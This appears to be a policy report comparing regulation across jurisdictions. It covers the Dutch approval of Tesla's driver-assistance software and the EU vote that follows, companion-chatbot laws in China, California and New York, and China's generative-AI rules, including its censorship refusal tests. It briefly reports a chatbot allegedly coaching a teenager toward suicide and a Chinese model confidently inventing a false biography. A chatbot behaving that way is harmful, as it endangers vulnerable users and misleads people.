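Under Article 40, authorization also obliges the Commission to immediately start adapting the rules to the new technology and, where the exemption concerns a UN regulation, to propose amendments to it. The safety group ETSC objected to this in a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). It argued that a vote on one product was really a decision about the future of assisted driving, which shouldn't be made by a committee behind closed doors. ETSC also reported that Britain and Japan wanted to pause the UN's work on these systems.

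### Who starts the maneuver

Regulation No. 171 treats traffic law differently depending on who decides to change lanes or turn. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), distinguishes three cases:

| Who starts the maneuver | What has to happen first | Traffic law |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | The driver commands it | The system only assists and doesn't ensure compliance |
| The system, with the driver's consent | The driver confirms the system's proposal | The system must aim not to propose anything illegal |
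| The system | The driver gets enough notice to react | The manufacturer must design the system to follow national traffic rules |

The driver is responsible in all three cases. The regulation acknowledges that a system might not always obey traffic law, because the rules are complex and vary between countries, and it relies on the driver's involvement to make up for this. The consultation procedure in the previous section was written for automated systems, so it doesn't apply here.

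Relying on the driver works well when the driver decides to change lanes and the car only helps, but less well when the car initiates the change, because the driver then has to notice a mistake and correct it within seconds. A Dutch driver on holiday in Spain may not know that the car has broken a local rule.

Tesla's software starts maneuvers by itself. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of its evidence, the company lists five exemptions that it requested from the amended version of the regulation. Two would let the software start maneuvers without asking for hands on the wheel, on highways and on other roads, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually. The others would let it:

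- start a maneuver even if the driver seems inattentive or the car is already warning them
- corner harder than the regulation allows
- exceed the speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic

The exemption for inattentive drivers is hard to reconcile with a regulation that relies on the driver to catch mistakes. Tesla defends the exemption with data on 513 million lane changes in North America. The car had issued an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them. Tesla takes this low rate as a sign that drivers were attentive, though it still amounts to about 13 million lane changes.

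### The Dutch authority's evidence

RDW examined the software for more than 18 months. Its own testing took over 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 test runs, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after questions in the Dutch parliament. RDW tested the software on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers that test cars had driven in Europe with the software, and checked how Tesla had collected and analyzed the data.

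In April the authority called the software safer than other driver assistance systems, but by June it said "at least as safe". The weaker claim may be enough for an approval, since Article 39 requires only equivalent safety. However, it gives other countries less reason to want the software.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the software had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant" or make clear whether the software was switched on for the whole distance. RDW required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. In late November, it said it still hadn't needed to intervene over a relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

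If no incident occurs in *N* kilometers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*N* (with 95% confidence). For 24 million kilometers, this upper limit is one incident every 8 million kilometers, so frequent serious failures are unlikely. We can infer very little about deaths from this distance, because only a few occur per billion kilometers on Dutch roads, and a group of ordinary cars would probably also drive 24 million kilometers without one.

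Tesla's European tests have a similar limitation. Its test cars covered about 1.6 million kilometers with no collision that Tesla attributed to the software. But Tesla's trained staff also drove about 3.1 million kilometers by hand without a collision, so the drivers may account for much of the software's clean record.

The company has much more data from North America. On each type of road, cars using the software had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust these figures for weather, traffic or time of day. If drivers mostly switch the software on when driving is easy, the figures will make the software look safer than it is.

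Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities are more useful for judging compliance with traffic law. A test failed if the safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or stop it from breaking the law. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests, but the drivers stepped in at about 7% of stop signs (191 of 2,707), 7% of the tests on avoiding bus lanes and 2.5% of traffic lights. These were trained test drivers, and an owner who has come to trust the car might react later or not at all.

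### What RDW did not publish

In its explanation, RDW says how much testing it did but doesn't give the results. It says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it, so it can't always release details. Other governments see more than the public because Article 39 requires RDW to send them the file.

ETSC had asked RDW nine questions in April, in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It wanted evidence of safety benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance systems that EU law already requires. It also asked how well the car monitors drivers, how much more slowly drivers react with their hands off the wheel, and how RDW had checked that the system would be equally safe in other member states.

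Tesla's summary lists its test mileage in eight countries, which answers part of the last question. But in June ETSC still saw no public evidence of an added safety benefit. Its letter to ministers, *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), urged them not to accept the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered ETSC's questions and there was meaningful evidence from Dutch roads. ETSC stressed that it did not oppose the technology in principle.

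Several governments accepted the approval without waiting. Lithuania was the first, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark had joined them by mid-June.

### Driving above the speed limit

The software these countries accepted had a setting called Speed Offset, which let the car exceed each speed limit by a margin the driver chose, up to 50%. A separate function, Contextual Max Speed, adjusted the car's speed to the traffic around it.

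The table below shows the effect of the margin on roads with limits of 50 and 100 km/h. It assumes the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. The last column shows how fast the car would still be going at the point where a car obeying the limit would have stopped.

| Limit and margin | Speed | Stopping distance | Speed where the law-abiding car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
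| 50 km/h, no margin | 50 km/h | 28 m | 0 km/h |
| 50 km/h, 10% | 55 km/h | 32 m | 28 km/h |
| 50 km/h, 50% | 75 km/h | 52 m | 66 km/h |
| 100 km/h, no margin | 100 km/h | 83 m | 0 km/h |
| 100 km/h, 10% | 110 km/h | 97 m | 51 km/h |
| 100 km/h, 50% | 150 km/h | 166 m | 123 km/h |

If a child steps into the road 28 meters ahead, a car driving at 50 km/h can just stop in time. At 75 km/h, it hits the child at 66 km/h. Even at 55 km/h, with the 10% margin, it hits the child at 28 km/h. The full 50% margin might not have been available on faster roads, because under the 2024 text of Regulation No. 171, a system may not assist above the country's highest speed limit.

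That text does allow drivers to choose a speed above the limit. But when the limit falls below the chosen speed, the car must slow to the new limit, so a driver who wants to keep speeding has to choose to do so again. The text also forbids a default margin above the limit, which would let drivers speed without making that choice each time.

Tesla's list of requested exemptions includes speeding to match the traffic but not the margin set by the driver. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on member states to reject both speed functions. RDW must have read the rules differently, since it approved the driver-set margin.

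The Swedish Transport Administration had already objected on April 30. It wrote to the EU committee that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended a vote against the software unless Tesla removed the feature. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, represents Sweden on the committee. It raised concerns with Tesla and RDW but said in June that it was still working out Sweden's position.

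Tesla answered that the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. Denmark's road authority likewise said that drivers were fully responsible for keeping to the speed limit. An Estonian official admitted that speeding was a concern but said Estonia had approved the software because the driver is responsible. Estonia hadn't decided how to vote, so accepting the software at home didn't commit a country to supporting it in the EU.

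The responsibility argument establishes who pays the fine, but it doesn't address Sweden's point about what happens on the road when thousands of cars can exceed the speed limit by the same margin on every street. With this setting, a driver only has to choose a number for the car to keep speeding, instead of having to keep doing it themselves.

Tesla examined 680 samples from its European test cars in which the Contextual Max Speed function had raised the speed above the detected limit. In all but 12, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. The cars may still have been speeding, because the function would also follow traffic that was breaking the limit. Tesla argues that the function can correct for a misread speed limit, and that driving much slower than everyone else is risky too.

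Misread limits seem to be a problem. In September, a Belgian road-safety group found that the software frequently exceeded speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Allowing a margin above the limit the car reads makes such mistakes worse. If the car reads a 50 km/h limit as 70, a 10% margin lets it drive at 77 km/h. The group also found that the software tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal.

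### The European and American versions

American drivers instead control speed by choosing among driving modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. A writer for Electrek complained that these modes had replaced a margin that drivers could set. Europe therefore kept a control much like the one Tesla had withdrawn in the United States.

RDW says that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable one-to-one. The two versions also came into use under different procedures, because the United States relies on self-certification.

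If so, RDW's caveat weakens both sides' evidence about European cars. ETSC pointed to American investigations of the software for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras couldn't see properly. Tesla's case relies heavily on North American crash statistics and on a study of driver attention that used the North American monitoring system. Greece's transport ministry complained that Tesla was citing "data from the other side of the Atlantic", although it eventually accepted that the software should reduce accidents.

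### Changes before the vote

Germany said it would vote for the software if Tesla renamed it and limited the margin to 10%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Nordic officials had also worried that the name "Full Self-Driving" could mislead drivers, and Regulation No. 171 advises against marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

On November 3, RDW approved changes that met both German conditions. Tesla had requested the changes, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). They renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" and cut the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%. Other speed functions are now off by default, and the margin returns to zero each time the car starts. This probably also makes it harder to call the margin a default setting, which the 2024 text forbids.

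RDW decided that its existing approval still covered the changed software and informed the nine other member states that had accepted it by then. About two weeks later, RDW approved further restrictions. San Vicente (2026) reported in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that drivers now have to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

Several governments then moved in Tesla's favor. Finland had shared the other Nordic countries' doubts, including about how the software would handle icy roads. Its transport agency, Traficom, accepted the Dutch approval in November, according to *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026). Italy's endorsement later that month brought the total to 12 member states, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026).

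France at first opposed the software, then decided to run its own tests. On December 4 its transport minister announced that France would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry also asked Tesla to monitor the software more closely on French roads.

The committee discussed the software at two earlier meetings without voting. The draft agenda for its next meeting, on December 15, is the first to include a possible vote, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. If Germany, France and all 12 of those member states vote yes, Tesla will have 14 of the 15 states it needs, and the states in favor must also represent 65% of the population. The Commission has said that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide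 approval, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

Sweden's original demand remains unmet, because the car can still exceed the limit.

### Did one willing authority lower the standard?

In the short run, it did. Tesla could choose where to apply, and RDW approved software that could exceed the speed limit by up to half, a margin that Sweden, Germany and France all considered too large. Smaller countries then accepted the same product. Their residents shared the road with these cars from April until November, and RDW had seen no need to change the margin.

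The need for other countries' votes then raised the standard. The timing and content of the November changes closely match Germany's conditions, although the Belgian tests and ETSC's campaign may also have contributed. Tesla could perhaps have offered a smaller margin only in the countries that objected, since the car can detect its location. But the committee votes on one approval for the whole EU, so the smaller margin also applied in countries such as Lithuania that had accepted the larger one.

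This worked because the Dutch approval was provisional. Under an ordinary approval to Regulation No. 171, Germany would have had to allow the software. Article 39 let the Netherlands approve it first without binding other countries, and gave large countries a reason to examine the software closely and the power to demand changes.

The same arrangement puts pressure on governments to approve the software. Each country that accepts it adds to the number of owners who would lose it if governments refused. Governments may also bargain hardest over things that voters can easily understand, such as a name or a percentage. The quality of the driver monitoring probably matters more for safety, but the public has much less information about it.

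The final result may still be weaker than the rule Tesla started from, Regulation No. 171, which originally banned any default margin. A driver can now select a 10% margin at the start of each trip. If the Commission authorizes an exemption that covers speeding, Article 40 will require it to propose matching changes to the UN regulation. Countries such as Britain and Japan, which have no vote on December 15, would then have to decide whether to accept them.

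## Companion chatbots under Chinese, Californian and New York law

Tesla needed approval from one European authority and could then ask other governments to accept that approval. No such procedure exists for chatbots, so a company that offers one in several places has to work out for itself how to obey all their laws. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are a good test case because China, California and New York have all regulated them. The laws in all three address users who forget they are talking to a machine, spend too long with it or tell it they want to die. This section considers a company that wants to offer the same companion in Shanghai, Los Angeles and New York City.

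### Five laws in three places

California and New York each passed a first law in 2025 and a stricter one for children in 2026.

| Law | In force | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | All users |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | All users, with extra duties toward known minors |
| China, interim measures | July 15, 2026 | All users, with extra duties toward minors and the elderly |
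| New York, Article 48 | January 1, 2027 | Users under 18 |
| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | January 1, 2027, but most duties from July 1, 2027 | Users under 18 |

The laws define a companion differently. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

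New York's first law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025), is narrower. It applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The second, *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026), drops these conditions and covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses.

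It was unclear whether China's draft rules would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted. The final measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and teaching, as long as these don't involve such interaction.

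A homework tutor that will chat about anything but never asks about feelings would therefore fall under New York's second law, but not under its first or China's measures. The companion in our example meets every definition, but China's measures apply to it only if the company offers it inside China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures don't mention foreign providers and probably don't reach services run from abroad.

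### One version for adults

The table shows what the company owes an adult user in each place, and the setting that would satisfy all three.

| Subject | California | New York | China | Shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is an AI | If a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | Always | A notice at the start of every conversation |
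| Reminders during long use | None for adults | At least every three hours | Every two hours of continuous use | Every two hours |
| Signs of dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | A prominent reminder that it is an AI | The Chinese reminder |
| Talk of suicide | Referral to a crisis service | Detection, then referral to a crisis service | Help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Referral everywhere, but contact only in China |
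| Reports | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | None | A safety assessment before launch | None; each report goes to its own authority |

The first three rows differ only in strictness, so the company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. For reminders, the strictest rule is the one with the shortest interval, two hours.

The laws also differ on what the reminder must say. New York's must state that the user isn't communicating with a human, while China's must draw attention to the time spent. A reminder that meets only China's content requirement would therefore break New York's law, even if it appeared every two hours. One message can meet both requirements. If it also suggests a break, it satisfies California's current rule, which requires a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors.

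In a six-hour conversation, the combined message would appear three times, after two, four and six hours. Separate timers would interrupt the user four times, after two, three, four and six hours. New York's law alone would require two reminders, so a New Yorker would see one extra message under the shared setting.

In City-Yuwa's translation of the full Chinese rule, the duty to give a reminder after two hours applies to anyone who uses the service for that long. The table in Latham & Watkins' summary instead lists the reminder among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence. A company that relied on the summary could leave most of its Chinese users without a reminder.

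### Contacting a relative

When a user talks of suicide, California and New York require the company to refer them to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. China requires the company to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details at registration, and to alert that person promptly if the user's life is clearly in danger or the user is suffering a serious financial loss. This duty covers adults as well as children. The Chinese draft also required the company to hand such cases to a human operator, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final text doesn't.

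Alerting a relative means telling a third party about the user's mental health. In China, a company may legally do this because the measures require it and the general privacy law allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal duty or protect life in an emergency. Neither California's nor New York's companion law gives companies a comparable duty toward adults. California's privacy law treats health information as sensitive, and a company that promised confidentiality and then alerted a relative could also face a claim that it had deceived the user.

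An American adult could agree in advance to name an emergency contact. The company therefore needs only a simple regional variant, with the contact compulsory in Shanghai and optional in Los Angeles and New York.

Requiring companies everywhere to notify a relative could easily do harm. Some people are in danger from the relative they live with, and others would stop mentioning suicide if they knew the chatbot might report it. Adam's Law addresses the first problem. From July 2027, if a child in California seems about to attempt suicide, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. China's measures contain no such exception.

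### Children: when the strictest rule removes the product

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of Adam's Law, which California named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025. According to a press release from the California State Senate, "coaching by ChatGPT" was to blame for his death.

On January 1, 2027, the law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexual content, but their replacements do not start until July 1. For those six months, California's companion laws will apparently require less protection for children than they do now, although the suicide protocol and the general disclosure rule will remain. A company that already sends all users a reminder every two hours can continue doing so.

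Once all the new rules apply, the company's duties toward a 16-year-old will look like this:

| Subject | California | New York | China | Strictest combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | No romantic interest or claim to a special bond | No suggestion of any personal relationship | No virtual partners or relatives | No personal relationship |
| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | A reminder every three hours, under the 2025 law | A time limit available as a setting | One hour per session and two hours a day |
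| Memory | Off by default; a parent can turn it on | No use of personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | No specific limit | Off for personal matters, even if a parent wants it on |
| Praise | No excessive flattery | No flattery | No pandering that causes dependence | No flattery |

Each row has a strictest rule, so one version of a chatbot could obey all three sets of laws by following the strictest rules. But that version couldn't suggest it is a friend or remember what the user told it yesterday, so it would be a poor companion.

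New York's limit on memory may even make the product less safe, because it covers information about the user's mental health and has no exception for safety. A system would need this information to notice a teenager becoming more desperate over several weeks. California's law avoids the problem by excluding information needed for the child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general could clarify this point by issuing regulations under the new law.

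The company may well decide not to serve children. California makes this attractive, because a company that keeps children out only has to check ages and publish how it does so. The penalties are another reason to exclude them. In California, a negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 per affected child, so a mistake that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. China's fines reach only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but its regulators can also shut the service down.

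### Checking everyone's age

To keep children out, companies have to check adults' ages too. In California, a phone's operating system will pass the user's age bracket to the app. Someone who opens the chatbot in a web browser may have to use another method, such as a facial age estimate. Regulations that California has proposed wouldn't let users simply declare that they are adults.

New York requires the company to offer more than one method of checking age. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. The company must use the information only to check age and then delete it immediately, unless New York or federal law requires the company to keep it.

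In China, users must register and give their age, and Latham & Watkins note that older Chinese rules on synthetic media also require identity verification. The company would break New York's law if it reused a Chinese sign-up page that accepted only identity cards, so age checks also need a regional variant.

A company could instead skip the checks and give everyone the children's version, which California explicitly allows. Adults in all three places would then lose the adult version because of rules meant for children. This would be an example of limiting a product everywhere to what every country permits.

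### Records that outlast a visit

From July 2027, if a child in California seriously self-harms because of conversations with the companion, the company must keep the conversations that show this for at least three years. The same applies after it has notified a parent of an imminent threat. The company can't delete the child's account during that time. China's measures give users the right to delete their chat history.

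These rules can coexist if one applies in Los Angeles and the other in Shanghai. California's privacy law lets people ask companies to delete their data, but exempts data that a company must keep by law. A company can also keep the records without breaking New York's limit on memory if it stores them in an archive that the chatbot can't read.

A harder case is a 16-year-old from Shanghai who spends July in Los Angeles, where the company has to preserve some of her conversations. In September, back in Shanghai, she asks the company to delete her history. California still requires the record, and China's measures have no explicit exception for records that foreign law requires, so the two duties appear to conflict. A car's location determines which country's traffic rules apply to it, but the company can't resolve this conflict by detecting where she is, because both duties concern the same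 stored file.

Few users will be in this position, and a regulator may never pursue such a case. But companies can expect most of the true contradictions to involve stored data, because a chatbot's behavior can change with the user's location much more easily than a record can.

### Reusing an assessment

The reports go to different authorities, but the company may be able to reuse some of the work. China requires a safety assessment before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, protection of minors and how the company handles users in crisis. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before the release of a new or substantially changed companion, and an independent audit by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need the audit until 2032.

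California will accept a risk assessment that a company made under another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. The text doesn't limit this to American laws, so parts of the Chinese assessment might qualify. This is weaker than mutual recognition, because California would accept the company's own document rather than a Chinese authority's decision. The company would have to add whatever the Chinese assessment left out, such as the risk of unlawful discrimination. Reusing the assessment could still avoid a good deal of duplicated testing.

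### A federal floor or a ceiling?

Other American states besides California and New York have chatbot laws. Colorado also requires age estimation, though Eichen and Leong report that largely the same techniques should satisfy both Colorado and California. Congress could replace some of this variety with a national rule, and the effect would depend on whether states could still set stricter requirements.

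If Congress required a reminder every four hours and made this a floor, New York's three-hour rule would stay in force and nothing would change for our company. If Congress made it a ceiling, New York's rule would no longer apply and the company could wait four hours in both states, but it would still need a reminder every two hours in China.

When a federal vehicle safety standard exists, federal law requires any state standard for the same aspect of performance to be identical. Carmakers therefore don't need a different headlamp for each state.

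The main attempt to stop states from regulating AI offered nothing comparable in exchange. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The law firm notes that the order doesn't override state law as an act of Congress could. Trump also called for a proposal for national legislation that would leave state child-safety laws in place. Such a law might therefore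 spare Adam's Law and New York's Article 48 but end the reminders that New York requires for adults.

Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states nevertheless sued OpenAI in October 2026, saying that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, that small firms suffer most and that the resulting delay helps China. Industry groups made related complaints about Adam's Law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce found the bill too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Opponents of a ceiling reply that Congress has passed no comparable protection, so overriding the states would leave users with less protection.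 They also value states' ability to try out rules before the whole country adopts them.

The companion example supports each side on different points. A different reminder interval in each state would cost very little, since the company can set a timer by location or use the shortest interval. Fifty different risk assessments, audits and age checks would cost much more. A national rule for testing would therefore save companies far more than a national rule for reminders. States could also reduce the burden themselves by accepting work done under one another's laws, as California does with risk assessments.

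The Justice Department's legal arguments are also stronger against some state rules than others. One argument is that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. It is weaker against New York's Article 48, which exempts conversations with users who are physically outside the state. In 2023, the Supreme Court also upheld a Californian law that effectively set conditions for pork producers in other states. The other argument rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A reminder that the user is talking to a machine is short and factual, so it should be fairly easy to defend. New York's ban on presenting "personal opinions" to minors restricts a much wider range of speech and is probably more vulnerable.

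The leading proposals in Congress in December 2026 would not impose a ceiling. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards, so any general standards would still have to come from the states.
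- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would bring something like type approval to AI in a country that lets carmakers certify their own cars.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

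None of the three is law. They target the most capable models, so even if one passed, states would probably still set the rules on reminders, age checks and calls to parents.

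## Chatbots in China: a separate version for one market

The companion company could handle most differences between Shanghai and Los Angeles by changing a timer or a sign-up page. China's general rules for chatbots affect more of the product, because they also cover what it says about politics and history. A foreign company that accepts these rules will usually need a separate version for China. Chinese developers have to decide whether to remove the restrictions from the models they release abroad.

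### The 2023 measures

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Unlike the companion rules in the previous section, they explicitly mention services run from abroad, and the authorities can block any such service that breaks Chinese law. The law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that research and internal use are exempt. The measures also don't cover a Chinese company's service for users in other countries.

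Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make their answers more accurate. The law treats the provider as the producer of whatever the chatbot writes. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example, by retraining it) and report it to the authorities.

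A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. An app that calls a model already on file only has to register with the CAC's local office and display the model's name and number. In its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by the end of October 2026. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) had reported 611 and 306 for November 2025.

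This resembles type approval, and the lighter procedure for apps resembles using an approved headlamp in a new car. But the measures provide no way to accept another country's tests.

The CAC also checks services after launch. By July 2026, its latest campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### The tests in the security standard

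The measures set no numerical limit on how often a chatbot may get something wrong. The limits come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 and supports the filing process.

| What the test checks | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | At least 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
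| Whether the model refuses when it should | At least 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | At least 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, nine concern discrimination, and the rest include copyright, privacy and unreliable answers. The questions a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass if its model refuses every question about China.

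With the minimum sample of 300, a model may answer up to 15 questions it should have refused and refuse up to 15 it should have answered. At this sample size, a model that would refuse only 93% of the forbidden questions in the long run would still pass by chance about one time in ten.

The two refusal rates appear only in an appendix of methods offered "for reference". The main text requires the 90% threshold and otherwise tells providers only to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation, questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its companies release new models so quickly.

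These pass marks are less precise than those in a headlamp test because the standard doesn't supply the questions. Two companies could each score 96% on quite different tests.

Parts of the standard also restrict the model itself. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering. Providers must remove illegal content from their training data and reject any source where it makes up more than 5%. The tests must cover every language the service supports, so a Chinese chatbot that also works in English must refuse in English too.

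### Staying out of the market

According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, six months before the measures took effect. OpenAI's commercial decisions therefore don't fully explain why ChatGPT is unavailable there.

A foreign developer entering the market now would have to file its service, obey the content rules and comply with China's restrictions on foreign investment. It would also have to answer for refusals that its customers elsewhere would call censorship. Staying out avoids all of this but gives up a very large market. The effect on users also differs from that of a missing headlamp, because they lose a source of information and are left with services that all follow the same political rules.

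### Apple's version with Alibaba

Apple has chosen to enter China with a local partner. Its AI features, Apple Intelligence, have been available elsewhere since 2024. On December 2, 2026, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still listed the Chinese launch for that month, as part of the iOS 27.3 update. Developers in China have been able to test the features since November 4.

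In the Chinese version, Siri can pass some requests to Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen also answers questions about photos and documents and writes original text, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Users also get translation, summaries and photo editing, but not Siri AI, the more capable assistant that Apple announced in June, or the other new features announced with it. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) attributes the partnership to China's restrictions on foreign AI technology.

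Apple needed several permissions:

- In July 2026 it received a first clearance, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*.
- In October the industry ministry, a different authority from the CAC, permitted Apple to put Alibaba's models on iPhones.
- In November Apple completed a filing that extended the service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

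If a model runs on the phone itself, the standard also calls for an on-device keyword list to check the model's output. The phone must update the list when it is online and keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. The Chinese variant may therefore need parts that phones sold elsewhere don't have.

Alibaba has to keep Qwen compliant for its own customers anyway, so the partnership probably saves Apple a good deal of work. In return, Apple gives up some control over what its assistant says in China.

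### Releasing the same model abroad

Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them outside China, where the 2023 measures don't apply.

Whether a downloaded copy of a model keeps the restrictions depends on where the developer put them, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. A filter that checks answers on the company's servers affects only people who use its service. If the developer instead trained the model to refuse, every downloaded copy will refuse unless someone retrains it. Every copy will also lack facts that were missing from the model's training data, unless someone retrains it to include them.

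A developer could keep a restricted version for China and publish an unrestricted one. It would then have to maintain and test two models, and the Chinese standard gives it no reason to do so.

### How much the models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for every model except Ernie Bot, in English. The table gives the refusal rates for questions in Chinese, and the share of answers that missed the key facts completely.

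| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% |

One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Users can recognize a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice that a confident answer is false.

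All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. This difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so English speakers using the Chinese models met many of the same restrictions. On 30 less sensitive questions about China, the gap between the two groups of models narrowed considerably. If the Chinese models had just been less capable, the gap should have stayed about the same.

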